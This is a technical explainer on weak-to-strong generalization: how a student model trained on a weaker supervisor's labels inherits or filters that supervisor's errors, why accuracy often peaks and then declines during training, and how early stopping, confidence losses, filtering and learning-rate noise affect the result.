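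The limit applies to squared error, which can misrepresent accuracy. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1, and the supervisor outputs one-tenth of the correct answer plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its squared error is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and its output has the right sign about 63% of the time. A student that filters out the noise but keeps the faint signal still has a squared error of 0.81, well above the limit of 0.65. But all its outputs have the right sign, so its accuracy is 100%.

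A pretrained student may also escape the limit if its starting point already contains part of the answer, because it then doesn't start from zero. The 2023 results are consistent with both possibilities. Students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap in chess, but they recovered most of it on the language tasks when trained with the extra term. Neither result tests the theorem, because the models were pretrained and the tasks were classification.

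### Which errors does the student inherit?

Part of a supervisor's error, called *variance*, comes from the particular sample it was trained on and would change with a different sample. The rest, *bias*, is the error of its average prediction over many such samples, and it arises when the supervisor's features can't express the right answer.

After training, both parts are fixed in the supervisor's outputs, so the student can average out the accidental mistakes only where its features differ from the supervisor's. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the task of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. One model might rely on the car's shape and another on its logo. The first model's accidental mistakes about shapes have little to do with logos, so they act like random label noise when the second model trains on the first model's labels.

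For linear models on fixed features, they calculated how much variance remains. The supervisor learns from n correct but noisy labels, whose noise has variance σ², and the student learns from N weak labels. The supervisor's features span d_w independent directions and the student's span d_s, with an overlap of d_o. The student's variance is

σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)]

and the supervisor's is σ²d_w/n. The student inherits the variance in the overlap however many weak labels it gets. Outside the overlap, the variance shrinks by a factor of d_s/N and disappears as N grows.

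In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, d_w was 200 and d_s was 100. With 10,000 weak labels and n much larger than d_w, the formula predicts that the student will have about 6% of the supervisor's variance if the overlap is 10 and about 46% if it is 90. Unlimited weak labels would lower these figures only to 5% and 45%.

Bias is harder to remove. Dong and colleagues show that the student's bias is at most the sum of two approximation errors, one for each model. A model's approximation error is the lowest error it could reach on its own features with unlimited correct labels. If neither model's features can express some pattern in the task, the resulting error remains no matter how many labels are used. If only the supervisor's features can't express it, the student may have a lower bias, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction.

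Variance therefore has to be a large part of the supervisor's error for this mechanism to help much. When the researchers reduced the label noise in their synthetic task until it was comparable to the approximation errors, the student sometimes failed to outperform its supervisor. They also trained an image model to estimate people's ages from about 20,000 photographs, using labels from five other image models. PGR tended to be higher when the student's features overlapped less with the supervisor's, and the benefit of additional weak labels diminished. Adding noise to the training labels also raised PGR. Because PGR is a share of the gap, and noise gives the student more error to remove, this increase doesn't mean that noisy labels produce better students.

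The supervisor's training procedure can also introduce error that a student can remove. Moniri and Hassani studied a supervisor and a student that share features and learn by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to prevent overfitting. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above its optimal value, no student penalty improved on the supervisor. If it was too low, the student could do better by adding the regularisation that the supervisor lacked. A student with a differently structured penalty, better suited to the task, could outperform even an optimally tuned supervisor.

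### Can there be too many weak labels?

In the formula above, more weak labels never hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes cases where more weak labels do hurt. The student and supervisor are linear models with the same p features and the same training rule. Both train until they fit their labels exactly, with no penalty and no early stopping. If several solutions fit, the rule selects the one with the smallest coefficients. The models differ only in their training data, which is n noisy ground-truth labels for the supervisor and m weak labels for the student.

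When m is at least p, the weak labels determine all the coefficients, so the student copies the supervisor exactly and does no better. With fewer labels, the student can recover only the part of the supervisor's coefficients that lies in the m directions spanned by its training inputs, and it sets the rest to zero. This removes some of the supervisor's error but also some of the useful signal.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the inputs vary. On average, the student retains a larger fraction of the supervisor's coefficients in directions where the inputs vary more, and the fractions across all directions add up to m. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, the student would retain m/p of both the signal and the error, and gain nothing. When the variation is unequal, the student can keep most of the signal in the high-variance directions and discard much of the error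 elsewhere. It still needs enough labels to avoid losing too much signal, but with too many it reproduces the supervisor's errors.

In the simulations, p was 400, n was 200, and the variance of the inputs in the i-th direction was i^(−α), so the variance falls faster when α is higher. The gain always disappeared at 400 weak labels, but the lower end of the range that produced a gain varied.

| α | Variance of the noise in the supervisor's labels | Weak labels (below 400) with which the student outperforms |
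|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | about 18 or more |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | about 39 or more |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, or about 30 or more |

The last row contains two separate ranges. When the supervisor's labels are very noisy, so much of its error lies in a few high-variance directions that a student with one or two labels gains by discarding most of what the supervisor learned. With somewhat more labels, the student loses this advantage before it has recovered enough signal to compensate.

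The useful range also depends on the size of the problem. For α up to 2, the theory predicts a gain for any fixed ratio of m to p below 1, as long as p is large. For α between 2 and 2.5 and low noise, the number of weak labels, m, has to increase in proportion to p.

In a second model, the student has more random features than the supervisor, and extra labels can become harmless. One configuration has 400 input coordinates, 20 of which carry the signal, and gives the supervisor 16 features and the student 320. The paper's formulas, which are exact only for very large models, put the student ahead between about 45 and 143 weak labels, then behind, then permanently ahead from about 649 labels onwards. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on whichever is smaller, the number of labels or the number of features. Since 320 features can't reproduce every function of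 400 coordinates, the student keeps filtering out some of the error however many labels it receives, and labels beyond 320 only make its estimates more precise. With more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, it would copy the supervisor exactly.

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) as evidence that too many weak labels can also harm real networks. In that paper, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained student language models from scratch to match the probabilities that a supervisor assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They varied the amount of training text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens and measured the students' error as cross-entropy on real text. Students larger than their supervisor outperformed it only over a limited range of token counts. With enough tokens, their error rose again until it matched the supervisor's.

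Busbridge and colleagues explain the end of that curve much as the linear theory does. A larger student can represent the supervisor's function, and it matches that function everywhere once it has seen the supervisor's outputs on enough of the data. But they say this doesn't explain why the student outperforms its supervisor in the middle of the curve. Their experiment therefore supports the upper end of the range in Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory, but not the proposed reason for the gain.

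The comparison is also imperfect because the language models were trained with weight decay, a form of regularisation that the theory excludes. More tokens also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of additional weak labels from that of longer training. The students had no pretraining, unlike those in the 2023 experiments, so it is uncertain whether a pretrained student would return all the way to its supervisor's level.

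### Accurate supervisors and useful supervisors

If a student inherits only part of its supervisor's error, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai showed that supervisors with equal error can differ in their value to a student. They also proved that, in general, a developer without correct labels cannot tell which supervisor is better, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

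The proof uses two worlds built from three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The first supervisor outputs 2u + z + v and the second outputs −2u + z − v. The correct value is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. Everything a developer could observe without correct labels, including the inputs, the supervisors' outputs and the trained students, is the same in both worlds.

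In the first world, the first supervisor has an error of 3.25 and its student an error of 4.25. In the second world, the same supervisor has an error of 11.25 and its student 8.25. The second supervisor's figures are the same with the worlds swapped, so a developer who can't tell the worlds apart can't know which supervisor to use. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, although the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first and 3 lower in the second. The misfit bound fails here because the truth includes v, which the student can't represent.

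The example also shows why the gain is a poor criterion for choosing a supervisor. In each world, the supervisor with the larger gain produces the worse student, with an error of 8.25 instead of 4.25. PGR has the same drawback as a way to compare supervisors, since a poor supervisor leaves more room for improvement.

A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose how to weight several supervisors. Li and Cai use n correct labels to choose the weights for a mixture of m supervisors' labels. The expected error exceeds that of the best possible mixture by at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² is an upper limit on the average squared value of a correct label. With labels of +1 and −1, five supervisors and 400 correct labels, this is at most 4/400, or 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has. The result assumes enough unlabelled data to compare the candidate students'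 outputs exactly, and it covers only linear learners with squared loss.

Charikar and colleagues had earlier proposed making the same decision by training a student on each supervisor's labels and keeping the student with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. They tested this on three datasets of molecular properties, with eight supervisors each. The method identified the best student on two datasets. On the third, the selected student had an error of 5.0, while the best had 3.8. The formula was less reliable as an upper limit on the student's error. All eight students exceeded their limits on the dataset with the most regular results, and some limits on the other two datasets were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The extra terms for finite data and imperfect representations were evidently too large to ignore.

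Some evidence beyond linear models also suggests that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't fully determine how much its student gains. Dong and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025) in which students gained less from supervisors more similar to them. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the supervisor could eventually make the student worse, because the student struggled more to imitate a much more capable supervisor. It remains unknown how often a less accurate supervisor is the better choice in practice. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured, but Li and Cai constructed those errors themselves.

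### The height of a plateau

These results can be combined for a linear student that fits its weak labels as closely as possible. Suppose the student can represent the truth and the supervisor has an error of 0.20, the lowest its features allow. By the quadratic limit, the student's final error is at least 0.034. The misfit bound is an equality for such a student, so its final error is 0.20 minus the misfit, and the misfit can be at most 0.166. If the misfit is 0.12, the error levels off at 0.08. More weak labels of the same kind won't lower it, but a different supervisor might, even one with the same error.

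That calculation needs the supervisor's true error, which requires correct labels. A developer who has such labels can test the student directly and get a more reliable answer than any of the bounds. The bounds are mainly useful for explaining why a plateau is where it is and what might move it. If the student has inherited variance from features it shares with its supervisor, labels from a supervisor with different features may help. If there is a part of the task that neither model can represent, changing only the supervisor won't be enough.

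No comparable calculation exists for a fully fine-tuned language model. Its loss is usually cross-entropy, its users care about accuracy, and it starts with knowledge that the linear models lack. Most of the bounds also describe a student that has finished training and leave out the extra error that a constant learning rate can cause. They therefore don't show how long a student takes to reach its final accuracy, or whether it was more accurate at an earlier checkpoint.

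## Why does accuracy often rise and then fall as training goes on?

A student usually learns patterns that many examples share before it learns anything that explains only a few of them. As long as most labels are right, the shared patterns raise its true accuracy. After that, much of the remaining training loss comes from wrong labels, which the student can fit either by memorising them one by one or by learning the regularities in the supervisor's mistakes. Both can make accuracy fall, but they take different amounts of training and call for different remedies.

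### Shared patterns first

Under cross-entropy, an example influences the student in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student currently gives to that example's label. Suppose the correct answer to 1,000 similar questions is yes, but 300 of the labels, chosen at random, have been flipped to no. At the start, the student gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the 700 right labels push it towards yes with a total weight of 350, and the 300 wrong ones push it towards no with a weight of 150. The student moves towards yes until it gives that answer a probability of 0.7, where the two sides balance because 700 × 0.3 and 300 × 0.7 are both 210.

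The student now answers all 1,000 questions correctly, but its training loss is still far from zero. To reduce the loss further, it has to recognise the 300 mislabelled questions by details such as an unusual word. Each detail occurs in few examples, so the student learns these details slowly.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) studied memorisation in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with some labels replaced by random wrong ones. As the network reproduced more of the wrong labels, its predictions on the training images contained more information about the label noise. Its predictions on images outside the training set contained almost no information about new noisy labels drawn for those images, so the memorisation was specific to the training images.

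*Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) shows the two phases, shared patterns first and individual wrong labels later, by tracking the probability that a network gives to the wrong label of a mislabelled training image. With 30% of MNIST labels flipped, this probability fell early in training, as the network learned to recognise the digits, and then rose until training ended. More label noise also lowers final test accuracy. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), the image network ResNet18 learned to classify small photographs at several noise levels. Test accuracy rose at first in every run but ended lower in the noisier ones, while accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, approached 100%.

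Networks sometimes fit the wrong labels before the right ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this on arithmetic problems and on MNIST with full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger training signal per example than a right one. An early checkpoint is therefore not always cleaner than a late one, although it is common for networks trained with small batches to fit the right labels first.

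### Where memorisation ends

The nearest-neighbour rule shows how memorising wrong labels can limit accuracy. It stores every training example and gives a new item the label of the most similar stored one. Suppose the classes are cleanly separated, and the training set is so large that this neighbour almost always has the same correct answer as the new item. Nearly all of the rule's errors then come from neighbours with wrong labels. If each label is flipped with probability r, the rule's error against the correct answers approaches r, rather than zero, as the training set grows.

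With r = 0.3, the single-neighbour rule reproduces all of its training labels but is right on only 70% of new items. Its PGR is zero because it is only as accurate as the labels. A vote among the eleven nearest neighbours would be wrong only 7.8% of the time, calculated in the same way as for a vote among eleven independent labels. Early in training, a network behaves somewhat like the eleven-neighbour vote because it averages over many examples, but once it has memorised its labels it can behave like the single-neighbour rule.

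*Distributional Generalization* (2020) demonstrated this end point in deep networks. The task was to sort 50,000 small photographs into animals and objects, with 30% of the cats mislabeled as objects. Only 3% of all labels were wrong, and most cats still had the right one, so a student that learned the majority label would have made no mistakes. A large network trained to fit every label misclassified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set, but its accuracy on other animals was largely unaffected. Essentially any good architecture trained to that point gave a similar result.

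But a network can also memorise wrong labels without losing accuracy on new items. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on tasks such as four-digit addition, with some wrong answers in the data, for example 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add and then memorised the wrong sums, yet ended with near-perfect accuracy on new problems. The mechanisms for adding and for recalling wrong sums coexisted even on the mislabelled examples. A plausible reason for the difference from image classification is that an exception tied to eight exact digits affects few other sums, whereas the features that identify one photograph of a cat also occur in others.

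### Learning the supervisor's habits

In the reward-modelling experiment of 2023, students far larger than their supervisors began to lose accuracy well before the end of the first epoch. When the student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. Memorisation can't easily explain the larger students' decline, because they had not yet seen any example twice. Burns and colleagues suggest that these students were learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern, which would lower accuracy even if every example were new.

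An experiment in their appendix tests how the type of error affects the accuracy curve. For each of several yes/no datasets, they made sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. One set contained that model's own mistakes. Each of the others used one rule for flipping labels: at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the items where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. For three datasets, they then tracked over two epochs how often the student agreed with the correct labels and how often it agreed with the wrong ones, which together determine true accuracy on a yes/no task.

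Students trained on labels with a real weak model's mistakes often improved at first and then began to reproduce the wrong labels. This happened much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. When labels were flipped at random, students often improved throughout training because they learned the correct pattern and not the errors. Two epochs may have been too short for them to memorise individual labels. A decline during brief fine-tuning is therefore more likely to come from learning the weak model's systematic errors than from memorising individual labels.

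A simpler experiment separated the two kinds of error within a single set of labels. The student was a linear classifier that used all the features a language model had computed for a set of science questions. Some supervisors used only the first few of these features, so the student could reproduce them exactly, and it was only slightly more accurate than they were. When Burns and colleagues replaced those supervisors' labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, the student did much better. They then added random flips to the labels of a 300-feature supervisor. The student ended close to the original supervisor's accuracy, so it had removed most of the added noise but kept the systematic errors.

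Students gain less when their supervisor is easier to imitate. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in every prompt, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Without that hint, larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which suggests that a small model's errors are hard for a large model to fit. The researchers warn that this may not hold for future models supervised by people, because those models will likely be very good at predicting what people say.

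### How a student can unlearn something it got right

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses an artificial task in which a student learns to do what its supervisor can't, then loses that ability. Each input has two useful features and one part that is pure noise. The features can be easy or hard to interpret, much as a dog's face is easier to recognise than its tail. In the main simulation, 40% of inputs have only easy features, 30% have only hard ones, and 30% have one of each. The supervisor is a linear network that can't use the hard features, so it guesses on inputs that have only those and gets half of them wrong. This limits its accuracy to about 85%, and it reached 85.1% after training on correct labels.

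The student, a network with one nonlinear layer, can solve the whole task. It learns the hard features from the mixed inputs, which the supervisor labels correctly using their easy part. Oh and colleagues trained the student on three amounts of weakly labelled data.

| Training examples | Accuracy on the weak training labels | True accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Rises first and reaches 100% | Stays close to the supervisor's |
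| 2,000 | Rises first | Rises more slowly but ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Stays near the supervisor's true accuracy, then rises | Rises first, becomes nearly perfect, then falls |

With 75 examples, the student mostly memorised noise. With 2,000, it also memorised noise, but it had enough mixed inputs to learn the hard features as well. With 20,000, the useful features were so plentiful that it learned them before it had memorised much. At its peak, the student was nearly perfect, predicting the correct answer even for training examples with wrong labels. With further training, its accuracy often fell and then levelled off at or below its supervisor's. A developer who examined only this plateau would miss the earlier peak.

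Oh and colleagues proved that an early, nearly perfect student exists in the third case, but not that its accuracy must then fall. They explain the decline using the same weight, 1 − p. Of every 100 examples, 45 pair a hard feature with a right label and 15 pair one with a wrong label. Early in training, these examples all have similar weights, so the right labels have more influence in total. Later, the student is almost certain about the 30 inputs that also have easy features. Suppose it gives their labels a probability of 99% and gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on inputs with only hard features. Counting each example once, the right labels now have a total weight of 30 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.1 = 1.8, against 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 for the wrong ones. Training on the wrong labels then undoes what the student learned about the hard features, until it is close to guessing on inputs that have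 only those features.

Memorisation can therefore help a model keep a useful pattern. With 2,000 examples, the student could use the noise in each input to fit a wrong label, so it didn't have to unlearn the hard features. The addition models similarly stored wrong sums as exceptions and continued to add correctly.

A test on altered MNIST images gave weaker support. On average, the student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 training examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but each average comes from only five runs. If the student's and supervisor's scores vary independently, the fall from 2.4 to 0.7 is about 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance.

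### Why the best time to stop depends on the task

A mathematical account of the same curve comes from Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They studied the random-feature networks that gave the quadratic limit on a student's improvement, with a very wide student that starts at zero and learns from its supervisor's outputs. Those outputs can be split into components, and the student learns each at its own rate. After training for a time t, it has reproduced a share

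1 − e^(−ψt)

of a component, where ψ measures how strongly the student's features express it. If one component has ψ = 1 and another has ψ = 0.01, the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second at t = 5. At t = 500, it has learned more than 99% of both.

Stopping at t = 5 helps if the first component is useful and the second consists of the supervisor's mistakes. In this theory, the supervisor makes errors because it has too few features, and those errors are concentrated in components near the limit of what it can represent. The student learns simple parts of the task well before it reaches those components. The student's error is the sum of a bias, which falls as it learns more of the task, and a variance inherited from the supervisor, which rises. The total is lowest roughly where the two are equal. If training never stops, the student's error returns to exactly that of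 its supervisor.

A single stopping time can't suit every task. Suppose the correct function also has a small useful part with ψ = 0.01. A student that stops at t = 5 misses most of it, and one that trains long enough to learn it also learns the supervisor's mistakes on the same time scale. Oliveira and Paquette analyse a mixture of this kind in which each part alone would allow the largest possible improvement, from a supervisor error of L to a student error of order L². When the parts are combined, the best student's error is of order L^(5/3). For a supervisor error of 0.001, that is about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, ignoring constant factors.

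If the supervisor can't represent part of the task, stopping training early doesn't help the student recover that part. In another of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, this limits the student's improvement over the supervisor to a constant factor. Their formulas are approximations that closely match simulations, but they assume without proof that the formulas become exact in the limit of very large problems. They also assume an infinitely wide student.

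### Can a developer stop at the right time without correct labels?

The usual way to avoid the fall is early stopping on held-out data. With weak labels, this works best against memorisation of random errors, because the student can't have memorised the new noise in held-out labels. These noisy labels rank students in the same order as correct ones, so agreement with them peaks when true accuracy does. At a flip rate of 30%, for example, a perfect student agrees with 70% of new noisy labels, while the nearest-neighbour rule, which memorises its training labels, agrees with only 58%.

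Choosing a checkpoint by its agreement with held-out weak labels fails when the student learns the supervisor's habits, because the same habits affect those labels. Agreement can keep rising while accuracy falls, as in the worked example with 1,000 test items. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, choosing the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the final checkpoint, and by about 10 points over the checkpoint chosen by agreement with weak labels. Weak-label stopping therefore obtained only about a third of the benefit. In reward modelling, stopping at the true best checkpoint raised PGR by about 5 points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

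Other stopping rules use no labels. Baygorrea and Gomes tested one based on the *statistical complexity* of the network's predictions, which is zero for a completely uncertain or completely certain prediction and higher in between. Their rule stops training when average complexity peaks. It performed about as well as established rules when up to 40% of labels were wrong, but much worse at 60% and above, where the peak came after memorisation had begun. It also did worse than established rules when each wrong label was the digit after the correct one, because complexity then peaked within the first two epochs.

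A developer who knows the supervisor's accuracy can also compare it with how often the student agrees with the weak training labels. In the run with 20,000 examples, the student performed best when this agreement rate was about equal to the supervisor's true accuracy. If the rate is higher, the student has copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. A rate at or below that level doesn't prove that the student is accurate, since it may have copied some mistakes and made others of its own. Estimating the supervisor's accuracy also requires some correct labels.

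Osband proposes changing the loss instead of ending the run early. His *horizon loss* multiplies the usual weight, 1 − p, by the probability the label could reach in the remaining training. For a label with a probability of 1%, the weight is about 0.99 if there is time to raise its log-odds by 10, but only 0.03 if there is time to raise them by 1. Near the end of a run, the loss therefore gives little weight to labels whose probability is still very low. In the MNIST runs with 30% flipped labels, horizon loss reduced the final probability of the wrong labels to about a third of its level under cross-entropy. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it improved accuracy by 3.3 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 7.3 points with 50%.

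The method still relies on some correct labels, because Osband used test accuracy to choose the setting that converts remaining training steps into expected progress. He also tested only random label flips. A supervisor's systematic errors may be easy to learn, so the student could give those wrong labels a high probability before the loss began to down-weight them.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to prevent imitation with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, the extra training term that greatly raised PGR on the language tasks when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. It replaces each weak label with a mixture:

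target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first 20% of training, so the weak labels dominate at the start. The weight ends at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.3 and reverse its answer. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers its confidence but still favours yes. The cut-off for rounding the student's probability to 0 or 1 varies so that half of each batch counts as yes. This is reasonable for the balanced datasets in this experiment, but it assumes that yes and no are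 equally common.

The confidence loss reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on items where the supervisor was wrong. It also made the choice of checkpoint less important. For students much larger than their supervisors, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop raised PGR by about 15 points with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Preliminary trials showed no significant improvement from several standard ways to limit overfitting, including stronger weight decay, dropout, averaged weights and a loss designed for noisy labels. This is consistent with the students learning a general pattern of errors rather than memorising isolated ones.

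The method reinforces the student's mistakes as readily as its correct answers, so it relies on the student being right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it failed in the experiment where the prompt stated the supervisor's answer, with an average PGR of only about 0.05.

### The replication on 21 datasets

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment, using Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. It excluded four of its 25 datasets because every model was nearly perfect on them. Students trained for three epochs, and the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest AUC on held-out weak labels. They also measured final performance by AUC, which depends on how a model ranks the items, not on its threshold for answering yes. PGR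 was positive on all 21 remaining datasets.

The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence for a typical benefit was weak. A paired t-test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave 0.079. If each dataset were a fair coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The contrast suggests that many of the improvements were small compared with the declines on other datasets. EleutherAI points out that the 2023 experiments also found little effect at roughly these model sizes, so its result doesn't contradict the large gains with GPT-4.

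None of the other changes improved results consistently:

- Two alternative losses did no better than cross-entropy. One rewarded confidence without rounding the student's predictions, and the other skipped examples on which the student was already confident.
- Students relabelled the training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent gain.
- Simple classifiers on the student's internal activations either made the predictions themselves, replaced the weak labels, or identified the most doubtful 10% of the data for removal. All three generally did worse than ordinary training.

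EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Alternatively, stopping training based on weak labels may have prevented some of the decline, leaving less for the other methods to correct. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with the checkpoint that had the highest true performance.

Filtering has worked better on mathematics problems. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from the supervisor and kept only the questions on which enough answers agreed. With Llama 3 8B as supervisor and the 70B version as student, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. It reached 81.5% when the improved student answered the discarded questions and the researchers added its most consistent answers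 to the training data. PGR rose from 7% to 121%, but this increase is so large partly because the supervisor and ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart.

Filtering too strictly made the student worse. On a harder set of problems, raising the threshold reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. Burns and colleagues had similarly found that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Filtering by consistency also misses mistakes that the supervisor repeats in all ten samples.

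## Does training come to rest or keep oscillating?

A student's weights usually keep changing after it has learned all it can from its weak labels. Each training step estimates the *gradient*, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, from a small batch of examples, and the estimate differs from batch to batch. If the learning rate stays constant, these differences keep moving the weights even when the average gradient is zero. Systematic label errors push in the same direction at every step, so they change where the weights settle. A model with a single weight is enough to show the two effects separately.

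### One weight, two kinds of error

Let w be the weight's distance from its correct value, and suppose that the loss on correct labels is ½hw². The curvature h determines how steeply the loss rises on either side, and the gradient is hw. Weak labels add a constant pull b, and the choice of batch adds random noise ξ with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². With a learning rate of η, one training step is

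w_new = w − η(hw − b + ξ)

The average push is zero where hw = b, so the weight settles around b/h instead of 0. To find how far it strays from there, let e = w − b/h. Then

e_new = (1 − ηh)e − ηξ

Each step shrinks the old deviation and adds new noise. When the two balance, the variance V of the deviation satisfies V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ², which gives

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

The pull b has no effect on V, and the learning rate has no effect on b/h. The table shows results for h = 1, b = 0.2 and σ = 1. The extra loss is the average of ½hw², measured on correct labels.

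| Learning rate | Centre | Standard deviation | Average extra loss | Steps to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.023 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 693 |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.07 and leaves the displacement at 0.2. It also halves the extra loss, because a weight that swings around its centre has a higher average loss than one that stays there. But the displacement alone contributes 0.02, so no learning rate can bring the extra loss below that.

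The variance formula is a special case of a result in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020), which points out that training of this kind converges to a distribution rather than a point. Earlier theories treated training as a continuous process and gave the variance as ησ²/(2h). That is nearly right when ηh is small, but the true variance is twice as large when ηh = 1 and twenty times as large when ηh = 1.9. When ηh exceeds 2, the weight overshoots by more at every step and diverges. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that with many weights, the steepest direction determines this limit.

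Other training settings change the spread without moving the centre. Gradient noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the standard deviation when the learning rate is small. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, increases the spread. Liu and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 for a common momentum setting of 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.01, almost the same as for a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum.

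A smaller learning rate reduces the spread only because it scales down the noise along with the rest of the gradient. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) also covers fixed-size noise added directly to the weights. A smaller learning rate then increases the spread, because it weakens the pull towards the centre but not the noise.

### A bound for a pretrained student

The bound that Yao and colleagues proved for a simplified pretrained student has the same two parts. The student has d weights, which form a direction of length 1, and it passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed nonlinear function. The correct answers come from one such direction and the weak labels from another, the supervisor's. Each training step uses one new example. Apart from a term that vanishes as d grows, the student's expected squared distance from the correct direction after T steps is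 at most

(1 − δμ/d)ᵀ (2 − 2τ) + [1 − (1 − δμ/d)ᵀ] (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- τ is the lowest correlation with the correct direction that the student may start with, so 2 − 2τ is its largest possible squared distance at the start. Pretraining has to bring the student this close.
- δ/d is the learning rate and μ is a lower limit on the curvature. Each step multiplies the weight on the starting error by 1 − δμ/d.
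- 7δG/μ is the contribution of gradient noise, where Gd is an upper limit on the average squared length of a single example's gradient. This term is proportional to the learning rate.
- 2φ²/μ² is the contribution of the supervisor. The constant φ limits how far the average gradient on weak labels can differ from the average gradient on correct ones, so it plays the part of b. The learning rate doesn't appear in this term.

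For a small learning rate, the corresponding sum in the one-weight model is ησ²/(2h) + b²/h². With Gd in place of σ², the theorem's noise term is 14 times as large as the model's, and its supervisor term is twice as large. The constants come from the proof, which replaces exact quantities with upper bounds. The proof also uses half of the pull towards the correct direction to cancel other terms, so only the remaining half determines the rate of progress.

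The theorem requires each of the two stationary terms to be at most about 1 − τ, so that together they stay below the starting error. It also assumes the number of steps is a fixed multiple of d, say αd. The factor multiplying the starting error then approaches e^(−αδμ), which is small only if αδμ is large. Even the guaranteed bound may therefore still be noticeably above its stationary level when training ends.

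The region where the theorem applies can be very small. For three example functions, Yao and colleagues could guarantee it only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, although simulations suggested that about 50 degrees was close enough in practice. The formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting where a particular student will level off.

### Is the stationary level a resting point?

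An upper bound that levels off doesn't imply that the error levels off at the same height, or at all. In this model, there is reason to doubt that it does, because the student can represent its supervisor exactly. If the student's weights equal the supervisor's, its output matches the weak label on every example. The gradient on each example is then zero, not just the average, so the student stops changing even if the learning rate is never reduced.

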